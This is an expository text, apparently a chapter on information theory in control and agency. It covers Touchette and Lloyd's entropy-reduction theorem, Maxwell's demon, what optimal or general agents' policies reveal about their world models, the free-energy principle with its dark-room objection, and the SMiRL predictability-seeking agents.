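Δ_blind is the largest reduction any blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it starts, so Δ_blind is large for a bowl, and the marble reaching the bottom is no evidence that a controller knew its position. Any reduction beyond Δ_blind must come from the controller's information about the state.

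Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof. Consider only the occasions when a sighted controller takes a particular action a. On those occasions, the starting states have the distribution P(x | a), and the results are the same as if a blind controller had always taken action a from that starting distribution. The entropy therefore falls by at most Δ_blind. Averaging over the actions gives

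$$H(Y\mid A)\;\ge\;H(X\mid A)-\Delta_{\text{blind}}.$$

H(Y) is at least H(Y | A), since learning the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the result. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X | A) is the mutual information.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. Neither action makes the position more certain, so Δ_blind is zero. A controller that senses the switch's position can flip it whenever it is on, which removes the whole bit of entropy using one bit of information. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the information and the reduction are both 0.531 bits, so the controller reaches the limit in both cases.

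### The string game

A guessing game shows how loose the limit can be. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, so the initial entropy is 5 bits. The player then enters a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind player should always enter the same string, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 twice as often as before and never 11111, which lowers the entropy to 4.94 bits. A player who can see the first few digits copies them and guesses 1 for the rest.

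| Digits seen | Output entropy, bits | Reduction, bits | Least information the theorem implies, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The early digits make little difference because only a complete match changes the output. The last column subtracts Δ_blind, which *Proof Explained* shows is 1 bit. If the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player who enters 11111 always gets 00000. This special case limits what the theorem can prove about every player, including one who faces all 32 strings.

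An observer can get a better estimate by testing the player on different inputs. If every string ends in 1, a player who sees four digits always matches, and the entropy falls from 4 bits to zero. The theorem then implies that the player has at least 3 bits of information. The estimate also improves if a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 other strings at random instead of the one it picked. Blind players then cannot reduce the entropy from any starting distribution, so Δ_blind is zero and the same test implies at least 4 bits, which is exactly what the player has.

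The harsher game also shows why Δ_blind has to cover every starting distribution. The inequality would be false if it compared sighted and blind players only from the same start. Suppose the computer chooses between two strings with equal probability, neither of them 00000. A player who knows which string it chose has 1 bit of information and reduces the entropy from 1 bit to zero. A blind player does best by entering one of the two strings, which is wrong half the time and raises the entropy to 3.48 bits. From this start, one bit of information improves the result by 3.48 bits.

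### From entropy to goals

People rarely want low entropy for its own sake, but directly replacing it with expected utility makes the information term redundant. The average gain in utility under any policy is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action. At least one pair does as well as the average, so a blind controller can match the policy by always taking that pair's action, provided it always starts in that pair's state. The maximum gain of a blind controller over all starting distributions is therefore at least as large as any sighted controller's gain. In a password-guessing game, for example, a blind player reaches this maximum when the password is always the same and the player always guesses it.

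It works better to keep the starting distribution and compare the controller with a blind copy of itself. The copy takes the same actions equally often, but without regard to the state. Write P_copy for its distribution of results. Then

$$D\big(P(Y)\,\|\,P_{\text{copy}}(Y)\big)\;\le\;I(A;X).$$

To see why, consider the joint probability of the state, action and result, which is P(x)P(a | x)P(y | x, a) for the controller and P(x)P(a)P(y | x, a) for the copy. Their ratio is P(a | x)/P(a). The average logarithm of this ratio is the divergence between the two joint distributions, and it equals the mutual information between state and action. Looking only at the results can't increase the divergence, so the mutual information is an upper bound on the divergence between the results.

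This bound applies to Maxwell's demon, a creature that James Clerk Maxwell imagined guarding a small door in a wall across a box of gas. The demon opens the door for molecules that approach from the left and closes it for those from the right, until all the gas is on the right. Here X is what the demon observes, A is the sequence of door movements, and Y is the final arrangement of the gas. A copy that moves the door without looking leaves each molecule equally likely to be on either side. If the demon puts all n molecules on the right, the divergence is n bits, so its door movements must contain at least n bits of information about what it observed. If each molecule independently ends up on the right with 90% probability, the minimum is 0.531 bits per molecule. The demon can get this information a little at a time by watching a small area around the door.

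The usual explanation of why the demon can't defeat the second law of thermodynamics assumes that the law is true and works out how much energy each bit of the demon's memory must use. The bound above uses only probability, so it also holds for systems with no physical entropy. But it doesn't give the energy the information requires. It also doesn't distinguish between effects, so a demon that sorted all the gas to the wrong side would have just as large a divergence from its copy.

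### Information needed to reach a goal

To bring in a goal, let T be the target distribution for the result. In each state x, the controller's loss is the divergence of its results from the target, in the order D(T||P). Let L be the average loss over states:

$$L=\sum_x P(x)\,D\big(T\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

If the target is certain success, this is the average surprisal of success. The other order would make the loss infinite after the slightest chance of failure. Let L_blind be the smallest average loss that a blind controller can achieve from the same starting distribution. With natural logarithms, the information that a controller needs satisfies

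$$I(A;X)\;\ge\;L_{\text{blind}}-L-c\sqrt{L},$$

$$c=\frac{2\sqrt2}{e}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\,(\ln P(x))^2}.$$

The proof starts with the blind copy, whose loss is at least L_blind. In a given state, the copy's loss exceeds the controller's by the average of ln[P(y | x)/P_copy(y | x)], with y drawn from the target T. If y were drawn from the controller's actual results instead, this average would be a divergence like the one in the demon bound, and its average over states would be at most I(A;X). When L is small, the actual results are close to the target. An argument similar to that for the square-root bound for decisions shows that drawing y from the actual results instead of the target changes the average by at most c√L.

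Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent has to run an errand. It can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home, and it succeeds only if it goes out equipped for the weather. A blind agent minimises its loss by tossing a coin to decide about the umbrella, which gives an L_blind of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.010 nats, and c is 1.53. The theorem therefore requires at least

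$$0.693-0.010-0.153=0.530\text{ nats},$$

or 0.76 bits, of information about the weather. The smallest amount that actually suffices is 0.637 nats, so the estimate is reasonably close. The example also proves that some correction is necessary. Without the square-root term, the theorem would demand 0.683 nats, which is more than the agent needs.

The older theorem implies nothing here. A blind agent that never leaves the house always fails, and because that outcome is certain, it has zero entropy. The blind agent therefore removes the full bit of entropy, while the successful agent removes only 0.92 bits because its errands occasionally fail.

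In a larger example, a computer service has six equally likely faults, numbered 1 to 6, and five possible repairs. Repair 1 fixes faults 1 and 2, repair 2 fixes faults 2 and 3, and so on up to repair 5, which fixes faults 5 and 6. A blind technician minimizes loss by choosing repairs 1, 3 and 5 a third of the time each. Every fault then has a one-in-three chance of repair, so the blind baseline, L_blind, is log 3, or 1.585 bits. A technician who always succeeds has a loss of zero, so the correction disappears, and by the theorem the technician needs at least 1.585 bits of information about the fault. That amount is also enough, because a technician who knows only whether the fault is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6 can always choose a repair that works.

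The older theorem gives a much weaker result. The successful technician reduces the entropy from 2.585 bits to zero. But repair 1 always fails on faults 3 to 6, so a blind technician who faces only those four faults can remove 2 bits by always using repair 1. The theorem therefore requires only the remaining 0.585 bits.

When the best blind policy isn't obvious, a simple procedure finds it. Start by giving every repair the same probability. Then multiply each repair's probability by

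$$\sum_{x\text{ fixed by the repair}}\frac{P(x)}{\text{current chance of fixing }x},$$

and repeat. Repairs that cover neglected faults become more likely. In the example, the loss falls from 1.655 bits to 1.616 after one round and approaches 1.585. After n rounds, the excess is at most log 5 divided by n, where 5 is the number of repairs. A similar procedure works when actions have random effects, provided that every outcome the target allows is possible in every state. Finding Δ_blind can be harder because it involves a search over starting distributions as well as policies.

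The loss in this theorem still differs from an ordinary expected reward. An agent that always carries an umbrella succeeds on half of all days, as does one that tosses a coin, but the first agent's loss is infinite because it never succeeds on dry days. The logarithm makes the loss infinite for giving up on a state, just as it does for betting nothing on a horse that might win. The theorem is therefore most useful when the goal is to succeed in every state rather than to have the best average.

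### Information that does not help

These theorems show that large gains require information, but a controller can have plenty of information and gain nothing. In the string game, a player who sees all five digits might enter the opposite of each one. The entries contain all 5 bits of information about the string, but they never match it, so the output has as much entropy as the input. Information also doesn't help a controller whose actions have no effect on the environment.

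A controller can also have information that its available actions don't let it use. Suppose a switch is off 90% of the time and the controller's sensor is wrong 10% of the time. When the sensor reads "on", the switch is equally likely to be on or off, so flipping it is no better than leaving it alone. When the sensor reads "off", leaving the switch alone is best. The sensor gives the controller 0.211 bits of information about the switch, but the controller can't use that information to reduce the switch's entropy.

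In other cases, the gain depends on how accurately the controller models its sensor. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that measures a deviation from a set point and subtracts its reading. Suppose a room's temperature varies around the set point with a normal distribution, and the thermometer's errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. A controller that corrects for the full reading replaces the room's deviation with the thermometer's error, which leaves the variance unchanged. One that corrects for half the reading halves the variance, which lowers the entropy by half a bit. Both controllers have half a bit of information about the temperature. The right correction depends on the thermometer's reliability, just as the gambler's best bet depended on the informant's.

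A controller also needs an accurate model of what its actions do. Suppose it sees the switch perfectly and its goal is to turn it off, but it confuses "flip" with "leave alone". The switch then always ends up on, so the controller removes the whole bit of entropy, as efficiently as the theorem allows, but fails every time. Mutual information with the state doesn't capture this kind of error in Q. *Proof Explained* lists, as a question for further work, a theorem about controllers that model the environment's dynamics. Harwood and colleagues approach that question in reverse, by measuring how much an optimal policy reveals about those dynamics.

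## What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

The previous sections showed how much reward an agent loses when its model has errors. One can also start with the reward and work out how accurate the model must be. Ana, who chooses between $7 and a ticket that pays $10 on heads, does not need a very accurate model. An observer who knows that she always picks the better option, and sees her take the ticket, learns only that heads has a probability of at least 0.7. An agent that faces many different choices needs a more accurate model to choose well, and an observer can learn more from watching it. Logarithms in this section are base 2.

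### One reward function

Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an observer learns from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. The environment has n states and m actions. The observer knows none of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and considers all possible environments equally likely. Each state has a fixed reward, and at least two states have different rewards. The agent always knows which state it is in and always takes the same action there, so there are m^n possible policies. The observer then finds out which one earns the most. Whatever the rewards are, the mutual information between the environment and the optimal policy is exactly

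$$I = n\log m \text{ bits}.$$

The proof divides the space of possible environments into regions, one for each policy, in which that policy is best. If the regions don't overlap and all have the same volume, learning the best policy shrinks the space of possibilities by a factor of m^n, which gives n log m bits of information about the environment.

An overlap would be a set of environments where two policies tie. The difference in value between two policies is a smooth function of the transition probabilities, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line on a page has no area. To show that ties have no volume, it is therefore enough to find one environment where the two policies' values differ. We can build one from any state where the policies take different actions. One policy's action there leads straight to the state with the highest reward,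 and every other action, in every state, leads to a random state. That policy earns more than the other in this environment.

An example with three states and two actions, A and B, shows why the regions are equally large. The policies AAA and ABA differ only in the second state. If AAA is best in some environment, swapping the effects of A and B in the second state gives a new environment where ABA produces the same transitions as AAA did in the old one, so ABA is best there. A second swap restores the original environment, so the swap matches the two regions point for point. It only exchanges coordinates, so the regions have the same volume. The same argument works for any two policies, with a swap in every state where they differ.

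The theorem covers discounted rewards, long-run averages and totals over a fixed number of steps, although if there is only one step, every state must be a possible starting point. It is much broader than Touchette and Lloyd's theorem about controllers, which concerned only a one-step reduction in entropy.

With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, so the optimal one carries three bits, one for each state. A full description of the environment takes twelve real numbers, because each of the six combinations of state and action has three probabilities that add up to 1. Even with each probability rounded to the nearest 0.02, the description would take about 62 bits.

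Suppose the agent takes one step and only state 3 has a reward. At first, the observer's average estimate of the probability that A leads from state 1 to state 3 is 0.333. Learning that A is the best action in state 1, which is a single bit of information, raises this estimate to 0.467 and lowers the estimate for B to 0.2. The observer learns nothing about how the remaining probability divides between states 1 and 2.

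The theorem also limits what one can infer about the agent's own model from an optimal policy. An agent that plans with a model Q earns the maximum whenever Q lies in the same region as P, however much Q diverges from P. One in eight possible models lies in that region in the three-state environment, compared with about one in 95 trillion in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. An agent in the larger environment is therefore very unlikely to find an optimal policy by chance, but its model can still have almost every probability wrong.

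### How the result depends on the observer

The environment determines which policy is best, so the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the best policy under the observer's prior. This entropy is at most n log m for any prior. Harwood and colleagues show that it reaches this limit for every prior that stays the same when the effects of actions are swapped, including the uniform prior.

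Many realistic priors fail this condition. In the earlier example, a delivery robot chooses between two tunnels in a depot with ten advertising screens. If the description of its state includes the screens, the robot makes a separate choice in each of 1,024 states, and the formula gives 1,024 bits for those choices alone. An observer who already knows that the screens have no effect on the tunnels learns at most one bit from them. So n log m depends on how someone describes the environment and what they already know about it.

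The theorem also applies only to optimal agents. A nearly optimal agent can take the wrong action wherever the difference in value between actions is small, so its policy may carry less information about the environment. Harwood and colleagues leave this case to future work, along with agents that choose at random, have a memory or see only part of the environment.

### Many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can pursue any goal from a large family, its choices reveal nearly every transition probability. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to some maximum depth, its chance of success is at least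 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens, Abel and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other and that there is no time limit.

Suppose a warehouse robot slips with probability 0.3 each time it climbs a ramp. Its task is to press either a red or a blue button and then climb the ramp ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds by slipping at most k times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds by slipping more than k times. It can always return to the ramp, so its chance of success depends only on the button, k and the probability of slipping.

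| k | Chance of at most k slips | Chance of more than k slips | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | blue |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | blue |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | red |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot with a 40% failure rate might switch at k = 2 instead, which gives an estimate of 0.2, but it can't switch before k = 2 or after k = 3.

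In general, let p be the transition probability and N the number of attempts, which corresponds to a depth of 2N + 1. At the switching point, neither button can be a hopeless choice, so the switching point can't be far into either tail of the distribution of slips. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how much probability lies in the tails, then gives

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}},$$

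where p̂ is the estimate. For the ramp, 100 attempts and a failure rate of 10% limit the error to 0.048. With 1,000 attempts, the limit is about the same even for a failure rate of 90%. An agent that does badly at very long tasks can therefore reveal as much as one that does well at shorter tasks.

The bound gives little information about rare events. Suppose the robot falls off the ramp once in 1,000 climbs. In 100 climbs it will probably not fall at all, so a perfect robot always bets on few falls, and the method estimates the probability of falling as zero. The error is only 0.001, but the KL divergence of the recovered model from the environment is infinite. Competence at goals of limited depth therefore doesn't guarantee a small D(P||Q).

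Richens and colleagues also prove that even if an agent is optimal at every goal about only the next state, its choices don't rule out any value for any transition probability, because if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal. This is consistent with the n log m theorem. In the one-step example, learning that A was best changed the observer's average estimate but did not rule out any value from 0 to 1.

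The two theorems give very different amounts of information because they assume different levels of competence. In the three-state environment, an optimal policy for one reward function provides three bits, and each additional reward function adds at most three more. An observer would need optimal policies for at least 21 reward functions to get the 62 bits needed to specify the environment to the nearest 0.02. Goals like the robot's can supply this information directly because each isolates a single transition probability.

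### A test on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent built a model from a record of random steps and used the model to plan. The extraction program had access only to the agent's choices and used a simpler kind of goal, a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table shows the average error in the recovered transition probabilities, over ten agents for each amount of training.

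| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The method still worked on average. As agents became able to handle deeper goals with an average failure rate of 4%, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal depth, as in the theorem.

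For agents trained for only 500 steps, deeper goals barely reduced the error, probably because the agents' own models were wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction method works. But because all the agents were designed with explicit models, it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

### Agents that randomise

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This method needs the limit because a robot that tosses a coin to choose its button always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about the ramp.

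Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as three slips in a row or ten safe climbs in a row. With a slip probability of 0.3, a perfect robot prefers ten safe climbs to three slips, because their chances are 2.8% and 2.7%, but it prefers three slips to eleven safe climbs. From these two choices, we can infer that the slip probability is between 0.288 and 0.302. For goals of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, faster than in the original theorem.

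Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on the average failure rate, and also allows random choices. One version of the resulting bound on the average error is about

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt N} + 1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

where δ̄ is the average failure rate. With 10,000 attempts and an average failure rate of 2%, this is 0.047. Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second, because an agent with a good average can still be hopeless at some goals, and its choices there may be misleading.

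### Agents that see only part of the environment

Cifuentes finds that the theorem for random policies still holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if all states look identical. With no time limit, an agent can achieve the robot's goal by pressing the right button and then wandering at random until it has climbed the ramp often enough. It needs to know the slip probability to choose the button, but it doesn't need to know where it is. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities at all.

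Nayebi uses goals about observations and asks what the agent must remember. Suppose a robot in a corridor sees the same wall whichever of two doors it came through. The next light is green 80% of the time after one door and 20% of the time after the other. A robot that doesn't remember the door must bet the same way in both cases. If it uses the doors equally often, it wins 50% of its bets when it could win 80%, so its failure rate relative to the best possible is 37.5%. Any robot with a lower failure rate must remember something that distinguishes the two doors.

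An agent's choices between bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices between such bets don't generally identify the probabilities. Choices between a bet and lotteries with known chances of winning do identify them, because each choice shows whether the bet is more or less likely to win than the lottery. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, a perfect agent's choices determine each probability to within 0.05.

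### Are the goals too artificial?

Harwood and colleagues object that the goals Richens and colleagues use are unnatural, and that success at them amounts to modelling individual transition probabilities. The ramp example supports this. Few people would want a robot to slip more than thirty times in a hundred climbs. The goal is in effect a bet on the slip rate, and an agent that chooses well between such bets at every threshold must have the right slip probability, for much the same reason that a proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast.

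Richens and colleagues had already pointed out that their proof uses only a small set of simple either-or goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably work too. Cifuentes's results strengthen this defence by making the goals simpler. But the goals are still bets on particular probabilities, and a warehouse robot could do every job its owners give it without facing a decision that depends on whether it slips 30% or 35% of the time.

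Nayebi accepts that the conclusion is relative to the tasks, since an agent need not make distinctions that its goals never test. Consistent with this view, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent competent at a limited set of intentions, such as picking up any block with nothing on top of it, must have a partial model that covers the relevant actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise defines a world model loosely enough to include one that captures only what its purpose requires, which is also the idea behind value equivalence. The original theorem is best read as applying to agents that are competent at these particular bets, and it is an open question how many useful agents are.

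### Information in a policy and a model in an agent

An observer can learn about an environment from an agent's optimal policy even if the agent doesn't use a model of that environment. For example, a machine with no sensors might always take action A. This policy is optimal in one eighth of three-state environments, so an observer who knows it is optimal gains three bits about the environment, the same as from any other optimal policy. The machine itself need not represent the environment. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about the form of any internal model.

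The agent studied by Richens and colleagues is harder to dismiss in this way, because it has to respond correctly to many different goals. In principle, it could look up the right first move for each goal in a table. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 attempts, the table would need 200,000 entries. But for each transition, the entries are all "blue" up to some threshold and all "red" after it, so the agent could store only the 2,000 thresholds, which are estimates of the transition probabilities. A compact agent that handles all the goals therefore probably stores something equivalent to a model, even if the agent never uses it to predict or plan.

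Richens and colleagues write that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they draw no conclusions about what the agent knows. The word "contain" in their title fits this result better than "need" in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). They add that a neural network's policy is a function of its internal activations, so any information in the policy must also be in the activations, where researchers can look for it.

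An agent with an accurate model can also plan badly, and the extraction method may then underestimate what the agent has learned. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for agents whose choices are nearly optimal according to their own model, whether or not that model is right. The same procedure then recovers Q instead of P, so an observer who knows the environment could measure the mismatch between them directly. However, this variant assumes that the agent has a model.

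Changing the environment is a better test of whether an agent has a model it can use. The post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* contrasts look-up tables, whose policies stay fixed after training, with idealised agents that model their surroundings and adapt. The two can behave identically while the environment stays the same. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, one that includes which variables influence which. Citing this theorem, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

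## An agent rewarded for predicting what it observes

The agents in the last section used predictions to reach other goals. Now suppose that an agent's only goal is to predict what it observes. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next observation, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what it then observes. A forecaster who receives the logarithmic score has the same reward, but this agent can also influence what it observes, for example by opening a door or closing its eyes. Logarithms are base 2, except in the part on free energy.

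Write P_π for the distribution of observations when the agent follows policy π. For any one policy, the basic identity still holds:

$$\sum_o P_\pi(o)\log Q(o) = -H(P_\pi) - D(P_\pi\|Q).$$

Here, both the entropy and the divergence depend on the agent's policy, whereas the entropy of the bent coin was fixed. The agent can get more reward by improving its model, which reduces the divergence, or by finding or creating a more predictable environment, which reduces the entropy.

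Suppose the agent can spend its time on a street, where it sees one of eight equally likely sights at each moment, or in a room that is always dark. The table shows its average reward in each place with an accurate model and with an inaccurate one.

| Place | Model | H(P), bits | D(P\|\|Q), bits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | accurate | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Street | gives one sight a probability of 1/2 | 3 | 0.456 | −3.456 |
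| Room | accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room | 16 equally likely sights, one of them darkness | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Learning all there is to know about the street raises the agent's reward by 0.456 bits a moment. Moving to the room raises it by another 3 bits, to zero, the highest reward possible. An agent with the last model would stay outside because it expects a reward of −4 in the room, but even a short visit would start to correct this error.

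A place can be predictable without being empty. For example, an agent also earns a reward of zero when it watches a clock that never fails, if its model takes earlier observations into account.

### Predictive processing and free energy

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think brains work on a similar principle. Predictive processing, which *Cultivating creativity* describes as an umbrella term for many theories, treats the brain as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below. When a prediction fails, the error passes upward and changes later predictions. An animal can also reduce the error by moving until its senses match the prediction. Sims (2017) notes in *The Problems with Prediction* that some supporters apply the theory to only some brain functions and others apply it to all of them. The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed,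 covers all living things.

Free energy here is a quantity from statistics rather than physics. An animal's surprisal is hard to calculate, because an observation can have a huge number of possible causes and the calculation has to add up all of them. Variational free energy is an upper bound that avoids this sum. Let z be the hidden cause of an observation o, let Q(o, z) be the probability the animal's model gives to the two together, and let B(z) be its current belief about the cause. With natural logarithms, the free energy is

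$$F = \sum_z B(z)\ln\frac{B(z)}{Q(o,z)}.$$

Since Q(o, z) equals Q(o) times Q(z | o), this splits into

$$F = D\big(B(z)\,\|\,Q(z\mid o)\big) - \ln Q(o) \;\ge\; -\ln Q(o).$$

The last term is the surprisal. The divergence is never negative, so F can't be smaller than the surprisal, and the two are equal when B is the belief that follows from the model and the observation. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives this formula and an equivalent one, in which free energy is how far the belief is from the prior, minus how well it accounts for the observation.

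Suppose someone hears a tap at the window. Beforehand, they thought there was a 20% chance that a bird was there and an 80% chance that a loose branch was. They also thought a bird would have a 90% chance of tapping and a branch a 10% chance. Their model gives the tap a probability of 0.26, so the tap's surprisal is 1.347 nats.

| Belief that it is a bird | Divergence, nats | Free energy, nats |
|---|---|---|
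| 0.2 (unchanged) | 0.516 | 1.863 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 1.427 |
| 0.692 (correct inference) | 0 | 1.347 |

Better inference about the tap can't bring the free energy below 1.347; only a better model or a different observation could. Averaged over all observations, free energy is H(P) + D(P||Q) plus the average error of inference. An agent that minimises it over the long run therefore has the same incentives as one that earns the log-probability of what it observes, with an added reason to interpret its observations well.

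### The dark-room objection

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that animals that minimise surprisal should find a dark corner and stay there. The paper is a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that animals minimise surprisal under their own models, not the entropy of their observations. An animal whose model already gives high probability to food, light and movement would find an empty dark room very surprising, while a cave animal, which does live in the dark, would not.

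In the dark room, H(P) is zero but D(P||Q) is not. Suppose an animal inherits a model that gives darkness a probability of 1/64 and divides the rest equally among the eight sights of the street. Its surprisal is 6 bits in the room and about 3 bits on the street, so it leaves the room.

This works only if the animal doesn't learn from the room. Suppose it treats its inherited model as a summary of 64 earlier observations, one of them of darkness, and adds each new observation to the count. After seven moments in the dark, it gives darkness a probability of 8/71, slightly more than any sight on the street, and from then on it does best to stay. A far-sighted animal would enter on purpose, since a lifetime of unsurprising moments would follow a few surprising ones. If the inherited model summarized 64 million observations, the change would take nearly seven million moments.

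### Preferences inside the model

A model Q that resists change enough to keep the animal out of the room is more than a forecast. If Q never changes, the animal can raise its reward only by changing P, so Q acts as a target distribution. Writing T for Q gives −H(P) − D(P||T), which is the controller's expected reward. The reply therefore brings in preferences through the model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* similarly distinguishes minimising free energy without prior preferences, which leads to beliefs that fit the world, from minimising it with them, which leads to behaviour that gets the agent what it values.

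A controller does best by making its most probable outcome certain, not by matching T. Suppose an animal's fixed model gives light a probability of 0.5, food 0.3 and movement 0.2. If its observations had these frequencies, its average surprisal would be 1.49 bits, but it could reduce this to 1 bit by only ever looking at a lamp. To keep the animal from staying in a bright room instead of a dark one, the preferences in the model also have to cover sequences of observations, so that food becomes very probable after some hours without it. Friston accepts something like this in the dialogue, saying that such models must include "itinerant wandering through sensory states".

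Sims argues that evolution can build some of these expectations into the body itself. An animal can learn from its surroundings that two solid objects can't be in the same place. But many species share the same surroundings, so an expectation found in only one species is probably innate. If it is built into the body, that would explain why contrary evidence doesn't change it. Cyanobacteria, for example, keep to a cycle of about 24 hours even without light, and a by-product of photosynthesis resets the cycle if it is out of step with the day.

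A stubborn model could plausibly arise this way, but it still wouldn't be a pure forecast. Natural selection favours models that help animals reproduce, even if those models are inaccurate. Selection among the lineages of seeds followed Bayes' rule only because every lineage had the same payoffs. When payoffs differ, animals may inherit a strong expectation of food because food helped their ancestors to breed, even if those ancestors seldom found any.

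The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out that hunger alone doesn't let the theory explain why someone would leave a dark room, because they can predict quite accurately that they will get hungrier. An unshakeable prediction that they eat when hungry would explain it. But a suitable prediction could explain any behaviour, so Sun and Firestone worry that the theory explains nothing. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that goals are predictions with high precision, meaning that the brain gives great weight to errors in them. Some of this precision is innate, and the rest comes from habit or from other people. High precision has the same effect as the count of 64 million.

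Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer with a harder case to explain. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to keep an eye on them. If a single distribution served as both forecast and goal, the forecast would push this person to drink too much. A much simpler explanation is that the person has a forecast, Q, that gives drinking too much a high probability and a goal, T, that gives it a low one.

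Another reply is that leaving the room increases surprisal now but reduces it later, because the animal learns something. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) defends this view. It works for an animal that will have to go out eventually. But an animal that can stay in the room forever already has the highest possible reward, so it gains nothing by learning about the street. The paper's agents go out anyway because they minimise expected free energy, which includes a term that favours gaining information.

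Another objection is that the principle is true by definition. Thornton, the information theorist in the dialogue, imagines robots that film a football match and minimise surprisal. One judges each pixel by its neighbours and ends up in a back room, looking at a tartan flag. Another understands the world much as people do and flees from a pink elephant on the pitch. Friston replies that evolution would select the robot with the lowest average free energy, and acknowledges that this is circular in the way "fitness" is in biology. Sims thinks the principle may have little empirical content of its own but could still guide research into particular mechanisms. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) argues that the principle avoids the dark-room problem only by becoming an idealisation that is literally false.

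### Agents that seek predictability

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested agents whose only reward was predictability. Each agent keeps a record of the states it has seen in the current episode. At each step, a simple model of this record assigns a probability to the new state, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of that probability. The agent then adds the new state to the record. The model represents how often states occur but not their order, so even a light that switches on and off at regular intervals counts as partly unpredictable.

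Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments, where things go wrong unless the agent acts. In their version of Tetris, pieces made of three squares fall onto a board 4 squares wide and 10 high. A growing pile keeps producing unfamiliar boards, but a board the agent keeps clear looks much the same from one step to the next. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent penalized for losing. In two scenarios from the video game *Doom*, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while agents rewarded for novelty jumped off.

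The table compares the estimated entropy of the states that agents visited. These estimates can be negative for continuous quantities, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Game | Random actions | Seeking predictability | Seeking novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 5.2 | 18.6 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −5.9 | −13.2 | −4.7 |
| Doom, DefendTheLine | 19.9 | −23.4 | 19.6 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 180.0 | 177.1 | 197.2 |

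In the first three games, random actions already lead to about as much disorder as deliberate novelty-seeking, and preventing that disorder takes skill. In Berzerk, random actions lead to nearly as much order as the agent can achieve by trying, so the agent learns little from a preference for predictability. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games for this reason.

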